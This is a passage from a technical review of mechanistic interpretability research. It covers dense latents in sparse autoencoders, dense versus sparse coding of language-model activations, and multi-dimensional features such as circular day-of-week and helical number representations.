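A pair of latents is a natural way to describe a quantity that is present on every token and can be positive or negative. Latents cannot take negative values, so one has to cover the quantity's positive values and the other its negative values. If the quantity follows a standard Gaussian and both latents stay off when its absolute value is below 0.5, each is active on 31 percent of tokens. The pair adds 0.62 to L0 and loses only 3 percent of the quantity's variance.

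Among the ten densest latents in their GPT-2 small autoencoders, Gao and colleagues often found opposing pairs in which the less dense latent looked uninterpretable. They conjectured that optimization had failed and that the less dense latent was cancelling spurious activations of the other. This would require both latents to be active on the same token, but the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the members of a pair are never active together. That finding counts against the conjecture for the autoencoders the paper studied.

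### Retraining without the dense subspace

If dense latents were purely a product of the training procedure, they would appear whatever the activations contain. Sun and colleagues tested this at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens, took the subspace spanned by its dense latents and set the activations' components in that subspace to zero. They then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. For comparison, they trained another after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with autoencoders of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

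Removing the dense subspace left far fewer dense latents than the original autoencoder or the comparison had. The workshop paper's abstract states the result more strongly, as no new dense latents. In a separate check, the number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training does not remove them.

This result is good evidence that something in that subspace causes dense latents, but weaker evidence about what it is. Dense latents probably lie in directions where activations vary a lot, so removing an equal number of sparse latents may remove much less variance. A stricter comparison would remove the same amount of variance. The result would also look the same if many sparse features overlapped in the subspace and a few latents summarised them. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of this kind and say that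 distinguishing them from truly dense features is an open problem.

### A stable subspace with unstable axes

The workshop paper also compared autoencoders trained from different random seeds. The subspace spanned by the dense latents was stable across seeds, but the individual latents were not.

The rotation argument from disentanglement research explains how this can happen. If two Gaussian quantities of equal variance are present on every token, rotating the antipodal pairs of latents that describe them changes neither the reconstruction error nor the activation frequencies. Real dense quantities are not exactly Gaussian and differ in variance, so some rotations may still give a lower loss, but the difference could be too small to lead training runs with different random starts to the same rotation.

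Agreement on the subspace suggests that the subspace comes from the model's activations, but the axes within it may depend on the seed. A dense latent can therefore mix several quantities even when each one is real. Sun and colleagues see a possible example in their position latents, where it is hard to tell the latents that track sentences from those that track paragraphs.

### What the dense latents track

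Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes. They chose the cutoffs for illustration and do not expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | What the latents appear to track | Test | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, start of text throughout |
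| Context binding | The current topic within a passage | More than 75% of changes under steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Entropy regulation | How evenly the model spreads probability over next tokens | More than 0.2 of the encoder row's length lies in the ten directions the output layer reads least | Studied at the last layer |
| Next letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share a first letter | Dense only at the last layer |
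| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other tokens | This grouping predicts activation with a score above 0.75, where chance is 0.5 | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One antipodal pair |

The evidence for position latents is relatively strong because it recurs across models. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents were the same in autoencoders of different widths. One activated more strongly later in the text and was active on about 40 percent of tokens, and the other activated more strongly earlier and was active on about 35 percent. Position is relevant to every prediction, so it is useful to store on every token. In Gemma, paragraph latents did not respond to artificially inserted line breaks, so they seem to track real paragraph boundaries.

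The evidence for entropy regulation is causal. Before producing output scores, the model divides its activation by a measure of the activation's length. Suppose the part the output layer reads has length 3, and a part it does not read has length 4 and is at right angles to the first. The total length is 5, so after division the part that is read has length 0.6. Without the unread part, it would have length 1, the scores would be larger and the prediction more confident. A model can therefore make its predictions less confident by writing to directions that the output layer barely reads.

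When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one such pair, the entropy of the predictions fell, as this mechanism implies. The effect was much smaller when they froze the normalization. The pair's activation also correlated strongly with entropy. However, other latents in the class had negligible effects. The test for membership is also lenient. Its threshold of 0.2 of a row's length is only 4 percent of the squared length, although a random row would have about 0.4 percent there. Latents that pass the test make up 40 percent of the dense latents at the last layer.

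Context-binding latents fit the usual idea of a feature least well. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers gave it at least 400 tokens of text and steered the continuation towards each latent in a pair. A language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the earlier passages that activated one latent or those that activated the other. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5 percent of the changes in judgement went the intended way, whereas about half would have done so if steering had no systematic effect.

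For the 11 best pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of continuations unclear when it saw activating passages from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent unclear when the passages came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction works as a register, holding whichever topic is active in the current text, though they cannot rule out a fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to describe. If the direction is a register, the activation may still be a sum of directions, but a label for the latent would be true only within one text.

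The remaining classes are less informative about what the model represents. The part-of-speech test worked well only after the researchers merged five word types into one category of "meaningful words", because most narrower categories had predicted poorly. The next-letter test found 114 latents, but only 21 were dense. Narrower ones, such as a latent for tokens starting with "br", were active on less than 1 percent of tokens. The principal-component pair persisted across different widths and values of L0 but had no clear meaning. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop precursor, had reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. The full paper narrows this claim, because dense latents other than the principal-component pair have little of their length in even the top five components.

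Together, these classes account for less than half of the dense latents. At the last layer, the next-letter and entropy classes alone could cover up to 60 percent of dense latents if they do not overlap, so coverage must be lower at some other layers.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the dense subspace persists through the network by measuring the angles between the subspaces of different layers, using latents active on more than 20 percent of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 another, while the last few layers differed from both. This fits the shift in what dense latents represent, from position and word type in early layers, to topics, to output signals in the last layers. Subspaces from 100 randomly chosen sparse latents per layer had almost nothing in common. This is a weak comparison, because two random samples of 100 from 16,384 latents would share fewer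 than one on average even if every layer had the same features.

### Penalizing frequent latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that Gated autoencoders might reconstruct activations nearly as well as is possible without dense latents. If so, JumpReLU's advantage would come partly from its dense latents, and removing them should worsen its reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues measured that cost. They added a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Up to a constant, a latent with frequency p then pays

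p + p²/p₀

where p₀ is the frequency at which the added term equals the ordinary one. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens pays 3.0 instead of 0.5, while one active on 0.4 percent of tokens pays only 4 percent more than before.

They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents without noticeably changing how often the others were active. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

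The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the latents' scores. An unweighted average showed no clear pattern. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each latent by its frequency, because a dictionary could contain thousands of interpretable latents for word pairs while a few uninterpretable dense latents account for most of the reconstruction. With this weighting, the penalized autoencoders tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU ones, though Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. The penalized autoencoders also became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point, which the researchers could not explain.

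McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a related penalty in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. An aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent that was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. The researchers also found that latents active more often were slightly less interpretable.

These results show that an autoencoder can do without dense latents, but they do not show that the activations lack a dense signal. Replacing one latent that is active on 50 percent of tokens with five that are each active on a separate 10 percent leaves L0 at 0.5 but lowers the penalty from 3.0 to 1.0. Together, the five could cover the same direction without making it any easier to understand. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and say it might also be happening in Gated autoencoders. A reader similarly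 objected in the discussion under the post that the dense latents might be a basis for a real dense subspace. One of the researchers replied that it was "pretty plausible" that something pathological like that was happening.

One could test this by measuring how much of a known dense subspace the penalized dictionary still reconstructs, and how many latents it uses to do so. If the dictionary reconstructs nearly all of the subspace, the penalty has only redistributed the dense signal among latents. If it loses most of the subspace, the effect on the model's predictions would show whether the signal mattered.

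### How much of the sparse assumption survives

The position and entropy latents are good evidence against the strict claim that every direction a model uses is active on only a few tokens. Dense latents are weaker evidence against the claim that few directions are active on any one token. If the roughly 105 dense latents at Gemma's last layer all came in pairs, they would lie along about 53 lines in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the other 99 percent of latents would still be sparse.

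Superposition gives a reason to expect dense features to have their own dimensions, because only rarely active features can share dimensions with little interference. A language model that uses position on every token might reserve a few dimensions for it, as the toy network of Elhage and colleagues did for dense features, and pack sparse features into the rest.

However, counting dense latents is a poor way to measure how much of the activation is dense. In an autoencoder with an L0 of 60 that explains 80 percent of the variance, each active latent accounts for about 1.3 percent of the variance on average. If a dense component held 10 percent of the variance, spread evenly over 500 directions, each direction would account for only 0.02 percent. The autoencoder would learn latents for almost none of these directions, and most of the component would end up in the reconstruction error.

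## Dense distributed coding as a rival explanation

Counting dense latents does not measure how much of an activation is dense. All of it could be, in which case the model would use a dense distributed code. In such a code, most components carry information on every input, and no dictionary of limited width can rebuild the activation from a few active directions.

### Dense over neurons and dense over features

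The idea of a distributed representation, in which a combination of neurons represents a concept, comes from neuroscience. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) find this more plausible for the brain than the simplest theory, which gives each concept its own neuron. They recount that the "grandmother cell", a neuron for a single concept, began as a joke, and that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" found in experiments also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow.

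Elhage and colleagues point out that people use "distributed" in more than one sense. Their example has sixteen items, four shapes in four colours, and neurons that are either on or off. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per item. A more distributed code uses four neurons for shape and four for colour, so that independent features have separate neurons. Another numbers the items in binary on four neurons, which stores more items than there are neurons. The extreme case is a maximally dense code, which uses the neurons' full information capacity and needs every neuron for every input.

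The binary code becomes ambiguous when items occur together. If a red triangle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, showing both produces 0111, which is the code for a third item. Elhage and colleagues say that a maximally dense code makes the most sense when items never co-occur.

An activation can be a sparse sum of features even when nearly all of its neurons are active. Suppose that an activation with 2,304 dimensions is the sum of 50 features with random directions. All 50 contribute to every coordinate, so practically none of the 2,304 numbers is zero. The activation is dense over neurons but sparse over features, as superposition predicts. Under the rival account, many features are active on every input, whatever dictionary one uses. Finding that most neurons respond to most inputs therefore does not favor either account.

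### How much each code can carry

The choice of 50 active features out of 16,384 carries about 486 bits, since there are about 2⁴⁸⁶ ways to make it. Storing one sign in each of 2,304 dimensions carries 2,304 bits, nearly five times as much. Recording the strengths of the 50 active features at four bits each adds 200 bits. If the dictionary had 16.8 million features, the choice of 50 would carry 986 bits. About 325 of the 16,384 features would have to be active at once for the choice to carry as many bits as the signs.

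This comparison favours dense codes only if the model needs the extra capacity. A trillion training tokens is about 2⁴⁰, so 486 bits is far more than enough to give every token its own pattern. A model might still need to store many independent facts about the context to use at later tokens, but nobody has measured how many bits that takes.

### What density costs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate a drawback of dense coding with colours. They represent red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and the others at 0, then falls on the same point as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3. White, with all three at full strength, falls on the origin, as does black. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point represents only one mixture.

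In higher dimensions the loss is gradual. Suppose that feature j has direction aⱼ and value zⱼ, and that a linear probe bᵢ reads feature i. The reading is

zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum over all other features j of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

and the sum is the interference. To see how it grows, give 16,384 features random directions in 2,304 dimensions and a strength of 1 when active. Let each probe point along its own feature, and count the feature as active if the reading exceeds one half. Each other active feature then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.021, and k of them together add one of 0.021·√k. The table gives the resulting number of false readings, along with k·ln(m/k), the compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery (before a constant factor).

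| Active features, k | Bits carried by the choice | Inactive features that read as active | Dimensions for nonlinear recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 266 | 0.01 | 160 |
| 50 | 486 | 6 | 290 |
| 100 | 875 | 130 | 510 |
| 325 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,270 |

A linear readout is useless for a sparse code that carries as much information as the signs, because false readings outnumber true ones almost five to one. With half of all features active, a probe corrected for the average interference would be right only about 65 percent of the time. A nonlinear decoder might still recover the features at k = 325.

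Garg and colleagues prove that this gap between linear and nonlinear readout is unavoidable. For linear probes to read every feature to within a fixed error, whichever k of the m features are active, the number of dimensions must be at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and a number on the order of k²·log m is enough. For k = 50 and m = 16,384, these expressions are about 3,700 and 24,000. Doubling k roughly triples the first and quadruples the second, while the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear readout less than doubles. Because the constants are unknown, none of these figures can be compared directly with 2,304. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probes does not improve the scaling.

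The proof uses the matrix of dot products between all probes and all feature directions, which has rank at most d, the number of dimensions. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every large group of features must contain a pair that interferes noticeably. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least 2k interferers. At least k of them shift its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those k makes the reading wrong.

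Such an input may never occur in text, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show how much this affects the limit. They use features that are either on or off and ask when a linear readout, followed by a bias and a ReLU, identifies exactly the active ones. If any set of features may be active, the number active at once is limited to the order of √d. Their exact formula gives 26 active features for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, even with the directions spread as evenly as possible. If each feature is on independently at random, the limit rises to the order of d/log n for n features, which is about 240 here. That figure omits constants. With the constants included and a one percent chance of failure allowed, the theorem guarantees only about 12, so the table's direct estimate is more informative at this size.

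Density also makes it harder for the next layer to compute with features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer can compute the logical AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, if few features are active. In their construction, the largest error term grows with the square of the number of active features and shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons. Doubling the number of active features would therefore require about 16 times as many neurons to keep the same error bound.

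Density does not cause interference by itself. A layer with 2,304 dimensions can hold 2,304 features at right angles, with all of them active on every token, and a linear probe can read each one perfectly. Elhage and colleagues give a biological example where features need to be active together without interfering. Visual neurons that encode spatial frequency have to represent white noise, which contains every frequency at once. Interference becomes a problem when a model needs many more features than it has dimensions.

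### Does language call for a sparse code?

The main argument for sparsity is that most concepts are absent from most text. This is plausible, but it does not directly imply that activations are sparse sums. Suppose each passage had exactly one of a million topics. A model could number the topics in binary and store the number as 20 signs, so all 20 dimensions would carry information on every token. A probe that matched one topic's pattern would score 20 on that topic and at most 18 on any other, so it could still identify the topic.

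It would do so with little margin, though. Hänni and colleagues distinguish between features that a hyperplane can separate and features that a probe can read with small error. They prove that when features are only separable, even another layer of neurons may not make their AND or OR linearly separable. The binary code also fails when passages mix topics, as it did for the triangle and the square. The argument for sparsity therefore assumes that concepts occur in changing combinations and that later layers read them one at a time. Both seem likely for language, since a passage can be French, legal and about a particular company at once.

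Elhage and colleagues note that large models know about people of very modest prominence, and that there are presumably more such people than neurons. A layer with one dense dimension per quantity could not represent them all. If each person instead has a pattern across all the neurons, and a passage names one or two people, the patterns are a dictionary and the code is sparse.

The lack of a sparsity penalty in language-model training is weak evidence for dense codes. Neuroscientists often suppose that the energy used in firing pushes brains towards sparse activity, and language models have no such pressure against large activations. But interference between features also increases error. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks without a sparsity penalty, and the networks represented sparse features in superposition and dense features in separate dimensions. Training for accuracy alone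 can therefore produce either arrangement, depending on the features.

A better argument for dense coding is that some quantities matter on every token, including position in the text, confidence in the next word, style and the current topic. The dense latents that track position and entropy support this, but they occupy too few directions to be more than weak evidence that everything is dense. The scaling results also suggest that not everything is dense, since GPT-2 small's reconstruction error fell much faster with dictionary width than that of Gaussian noise.

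The interference estimates above also assume that features occur independently. In language they don't, and correlated features could interfere more often than they would by chance. But Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models tended to place features that occur together at right angles to each other, which would reduce interference between the features most likely to be active at the same time.

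### A sparse part plus a dense part

If a layer has both kinds of structure, one can fit both at once. Robust principal component analysis does this for a matrix M of data, with one activation per row. It splits M into L + S by minimising

‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁

where ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values, which favours a matrix of low rank, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of S. A low-rank L confines the dense part to a few directions shared by all tokens. The method does not suit activations as it stands, because it wants S to be sparse over neurons. A version for superposition would replace S with sparse codes multiplied by a dictionary.

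Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, study a model of that kind, y = Ax + Bu. The vector x is dense, u is sparse, and B has more columns than y has dimensions. With A and B known, they minimise

‖Ax‖² + ‖u‖₁ subject to y = Ax + Bu

and prove that under certain conditions this recovers both parts. The split is unique if any 2s columns of B are linearly independent, where s is the number of active entries in u, and if the space spanned by A shares no direction with the span of any 2s or fewer columns that include the active ones. Otherwise one could move part of the signal from Ax to Bu without changing y. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 50 active features and a 50-dimensional dense part, the smallest angle between the two spaces is typically about 70 degrees, so the condition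 is easy to meet. In simulations, recovery became harder as A gained columns.

With A and B unknown, they learn both by minimising, over many examples,

½‖y − Ax − Bu‖² + (1/(2λₓ))‖Ax‖² + λᵤ‖u‖₁

The uniqueness theorem does not cover this harder problem. They tested it on images, using a network they call DenSaE. On handwritten digits, in a model with 25 dense and 375 sparse columns, dense columns made up 28 percent of the 50 columns most important for reconstruction and none of those most important for classification. Dense columns did contribute to classification when the network was trained on both tasks together, so the dense parts may still be of interest.

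Tasissa and colleagues also tested a purely sparse network that learned a separate threshold for each column. On noisy photographs, its columns fell into three groups. Some had high thresholds and were never active, most were sparse, and a few had low thresholds and were dense. The network removed noise about as well as DenSaE. Both scored 24.81 at one noise level, and at a lower level the sparse network scored 27.75 and DenSaE scored 27.70. Tasissa and colleagues conclude that the sparse network had implicitly learned the dense-and-sparse model. The dead, sparse and dense latents in language-model autoencoders look like the same three groups, which suggests that dense latents can arise when a sparse model fits data that has a dense part.

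Fitting the combined model to activations would show how much a dense term of rank r lowers the error when the dictionary's width and L0 stay fixed. If most of the reduction came from the first 50 dimensions, the dense part would be small. If the error kept falling steadily until r was close to d, little would be left for the sparse part to explain. A lower error alone would not prove that the added term is dense, because a low-rank term also captures directions where many common sparse features add up. One would also have to check whether the coefficients x become sparse in some other dictionary, which would mean that the first fit missed a sparse code.

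### Reasoning as a test case

Reasoning is a plausible candidate for dense coding, since the same argument can take many forms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses its model of one strong direction plus an evenly spread remainder to describe an activation on reasoning text:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as the word "wait", and g is Gaussian variation spread evenly over k − 1 further directions. The variation stands for differences in wording, steps and layout between equivalent pieces of reasoning. The dictionary W consists of all k directions, at right angles, so it could reproduce h exactly. The code z minimises ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

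Because the directions are at right angles, each entry of the code has its own solution. It is the coordinate of h along that direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the coordinate is smaller than that. The coordinates of the dense part have a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows while the threshold stays put. In units of that standard deviation the threshold is u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b), and the expected squared length recovered from the dense part is at most

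b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u

Suppose a = b = 1, so that the cue and the dense part are equally strong, and λ = 0.2. The code keeps 0.9² = 81 percent of the cue's squared length for any k. By direct calculation, it keeps 15 percent of the dense part's squared length when k = 100, 1.2 percent when k = 400 and 0.04 percent when k = 900. A search for "reasoning latents" would then find the cue. This shows how sparsity would distort a dense representation of reasoning, but the density is an assumption of the model, and the paper offers the analysis only as motivation for its experiments.

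The researchers ranked latents by how much more strongly they responded to reasoning traces than to ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens that each latent responded to most strongly. Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates responded, counting small effects. On the mathematics data, 90 of the 100 candidates responded at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, 58 of them strongly. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, 45 responded, 23 of them strongly.

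For the latents that did not respond, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and wrote counterexamples over up to ten rounds. It tried to push the latent's activation above half its previous maximum with text that contained no reasoning, and below 5 percent of that maximum with paraphrases of real reasoning. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

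In a small steering test, the researchers amplified three top candidate latents in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on the GPQA science questions fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent, and accuracy on the AIME mathematics problems fell for two of the three. The researchers describe these changes as minimal in the abstract, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 24 points. Amplifying a latent enough to disrupt the model can lower accuracy regardless of what the latent represents.

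The result is equally consistent with dense and sparse representations of reasoning. "Reasoning" covers many operations, such as checking a step or considering a case, and each could have its own feature without any single feature tracking the whole. The paper allows for this possibility and for a nonlinear representation. The criteria are also strict, so a score of zero would be more informative if a simple concept, such as French text, had passed the same test.

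### Observations that separate the accounts

Much of the evidence cited in this debate fits both accounts. The table lists it alongside observations that could distinguish the two. Here, a "dense code" is one in which nearly all of a layer's features are active on every input.

| Observation | Sparse sum of features | Dense code |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every neuron is active on every input | Expected | Expected |
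| A linear probe reads a given property well | Expected | Expected if the property has its own dimension |
| No single latent tracks a broad behaviour | Expected if many features make up the behaviour | Expected |
| A low-rank term lowers the reconstruction error | Possible if common features dominate the variance | Expected |
| Probes read far more distinct properties than there are dimensions, with small error on new text | Expected | Not expected |
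| A probe errs when particular unrelated features are present | Expected, since their directions overlap | Not expected if features are at right angles |
| A sparse code reconstructs better than it could on matched Gaussian data | Expected | Not expected if the dense code is close to Gaussian |

Counting the possible sets of active latents gives a rough version of the last test for Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on this model with 160 active latents out of 73,728. A set of 160 latents can reproduce only the part of an activation that lies in the space they span. If activations were Gaussian with equal variance in all 2,304 dimensions, a given set would capture 7 percent of an activation's squared length on average, and its chance of capturing more than 73 percent would be about one in 2¹⁶⁴¹. There are about 2¹⁶⁴¹ possible sets, so for a typical activation even the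 best set would capture no more than about 73 percent, however good the dictionary and the encoder.

The trained autoencoders explained 85 and 89 percent of the variance at the two Gemma layers. This rules out a Gaussian code spread evenly over the whole space, but not one confined to fewer dimensions, because with about 1,600 dimensions the same calculation allows 85 percent. Training the same autoencoder on a covariance-matched Gaussian would show how much of the 85 percent such a code could account for.

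## Features that occupy more than one dimension

The last rival account keeps sparsity, which a dense code gives up, but lets one feature fill a plane or trace a curve.

### When one direction is too few

Suppose a model has to represent the days of the week. If it put them on a line, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, Sunday and Monday would be furthest apart, and "one day later" would mean +1 for six of the days and −6 for Sunday. If it gave each day its own direction at right angles to the others, Tuesday would be no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. On a circle, day j sits at

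(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

so neighbouring days are close together, and "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. This takes two dimensions, because each coordinate alone mixes up distant days. The first is the same for Monday and Saturday, for instance.

Papers on such features make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- A feature spans a plane or a larger subspace, but its contribution still adds to those of other features.
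- Within that subspace, the feature's values lie on a curve, such as a circle.
- The code is not additive, so no fixed direction or subspace belongs to the feature.

The evidence for the first two comes from language models, while the evidence for a non-additive code comes from small recurrent networks.

### Testing whether a feature splits

Two unrelated features that appear in the same texts also span a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define when a feature with several dimensions is really one feature. They rotate and shift its values and divide the coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation makes the joint distribution p(a, b) satisfy either of two conditions:

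- It is separable, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so the two groups are independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- It is a mixture, meaning that b stays at zero on some share of the inputs and those inputs do not overlap with the rest. An example is a code with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside one thin band, where |v·f + c| is less than a tenth of its root-mean-square value for some direction v and offset c. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

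Seven equally common points evenly spaced on a circle, one for each day of the week, do well on both tests. By direct calculation, their two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits at every rotation, and no band holds more than two of the points. If each day instead had its own perpendicular direction, one band would hold six of the seven points, such as every day except Monday.

The definition of an irreducible feature depends only on the feature's statistics, not on how the model uses it. Any Gaussian cloud counts as separable because some rotation makes its coordinates independent, even if the model always uses those coordinates together. Conversely, two quantities that always occur together and depend on each other in the text can count as one irreducible feature, even if the model uses each separately.

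### The search through autoencoder latents

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in sparse autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 small and three layers of Mistral 7B. They grouped the decoder directions by cosine similarity, expecting a sparse autoencoder to cover a plane with many similar latents. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the principal components of each reconstruction.

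"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports that GPT-2 represents the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century as circles, each in the right order. Mistral has circles for days and months. The circles are usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

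The calendar order is hard to attribute to chance. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, and twelve points in about 20 million. The autoencoders were not given calendar labels, although the researchers chose the components that showed the circles best.

Engels and colleagues had spotted the GPT-2 circles by eye before scoring them. Among 1,000 groups of latents, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th when the two indices were combined. A different way of combining the indices moved the months to 105th. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples. Such features may be rare, they may have more than two dimensions, or finding them may require a better search method. The result shows that irreducible features exist but provides little evidence of how much of an activation they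 account for.

### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems right, and Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a circular representation is evidently not enough for the arithmetic.

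To intervene on the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the top five principal components of the starting day's activation to a point on a circle. They then replaced that point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. It usually did better than replacing only the top five components, but that comparison is uneven. Replacing only those components left the rest of the original activation in place, which could still contain information about the original day.

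To test the circle more directly, the researchers moved Mistral's activation to a grid of points inside and outside it, and the results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day. The researchers also repeated the intervention using the plane found from the autoencoder's latents. At layer 8, the average logit difference, which is more negative when the switch is more successful, was −2.01 for this plane and −2.58 for the ordinary circular probe. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still scored −2.32, while the ordinary probe scored 0.029. This is good evidence that the plane is a stable part of the model and did not arise from the arithmetic prompts.

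### Number helices

Numbers have an order, like years, and repeating patterns, like days. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the integers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as C·B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) contains nine values: a itself, and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

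for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A single pair plus the linear term would trace a helix. The short periods track parity and the last digit.

They tested each fit by running the model on a prompt with a different first number and replacing that number's activation with the fitted vector for a. The score is the resulting rise in the logit of the correct answer. The table gives each fit's best score over GPT-J's layers, as a percentage of the best score from patching in the whole original activation. Like the helix, the other three fits have nine dimensions or fewer.

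| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

(On a mod 2 even the whole activation has little effect, so small differences can push a percentage above 100.)

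For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the whole activation, compared with 74 percent for the principal components. The nine principal components capture as much variance as any nine dimensions can, so the helix must capture directions that matter more to the answer. On division, multiplication and the equation, the helix recovers less of the effect than the principal components do, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the representation may contain structure their formula misses.

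The helix may also be several features. When a is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, its parity is independent of its remainder on division by 5, so the parity coordinate and the circle with period 5 would be separable without the helix's other terms. The helix as a whole is inseparable only because it includes terms that distinguish every number.

### Counting characters

In documents with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where lines break, although it receives text as tokens, not characters. For *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15 to 150 characters.

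The number of characters since the last line break appears to occupy more than one dimension. The average layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance in these averages. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which by itself would suggest a feature with one direction.

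A linear probe can work well on a curve, because a curve can advance steadily along one axis while it bends in others. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. A set of 150 separate probes, one for each count, also had an error of five characters. So probe accuracy cannot show whether the underlying shape is a line or a curve.

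Setting the count's subspace to zero greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not produce this pattern. In one prompt, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers edited only the subspace's six dimensions. These tests show that the subspace matters, but they are weaker evidence that the curve does, since the researchers moved activations between points already on it.

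The exact shape may also vary between models and ranges of counts. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealized helix had an R² of only 0.18 in another model, over counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix directions at layer 5 had little effect on line breaks at narrower widths, but the error grew as lines became wider.

### Why a feature might curve

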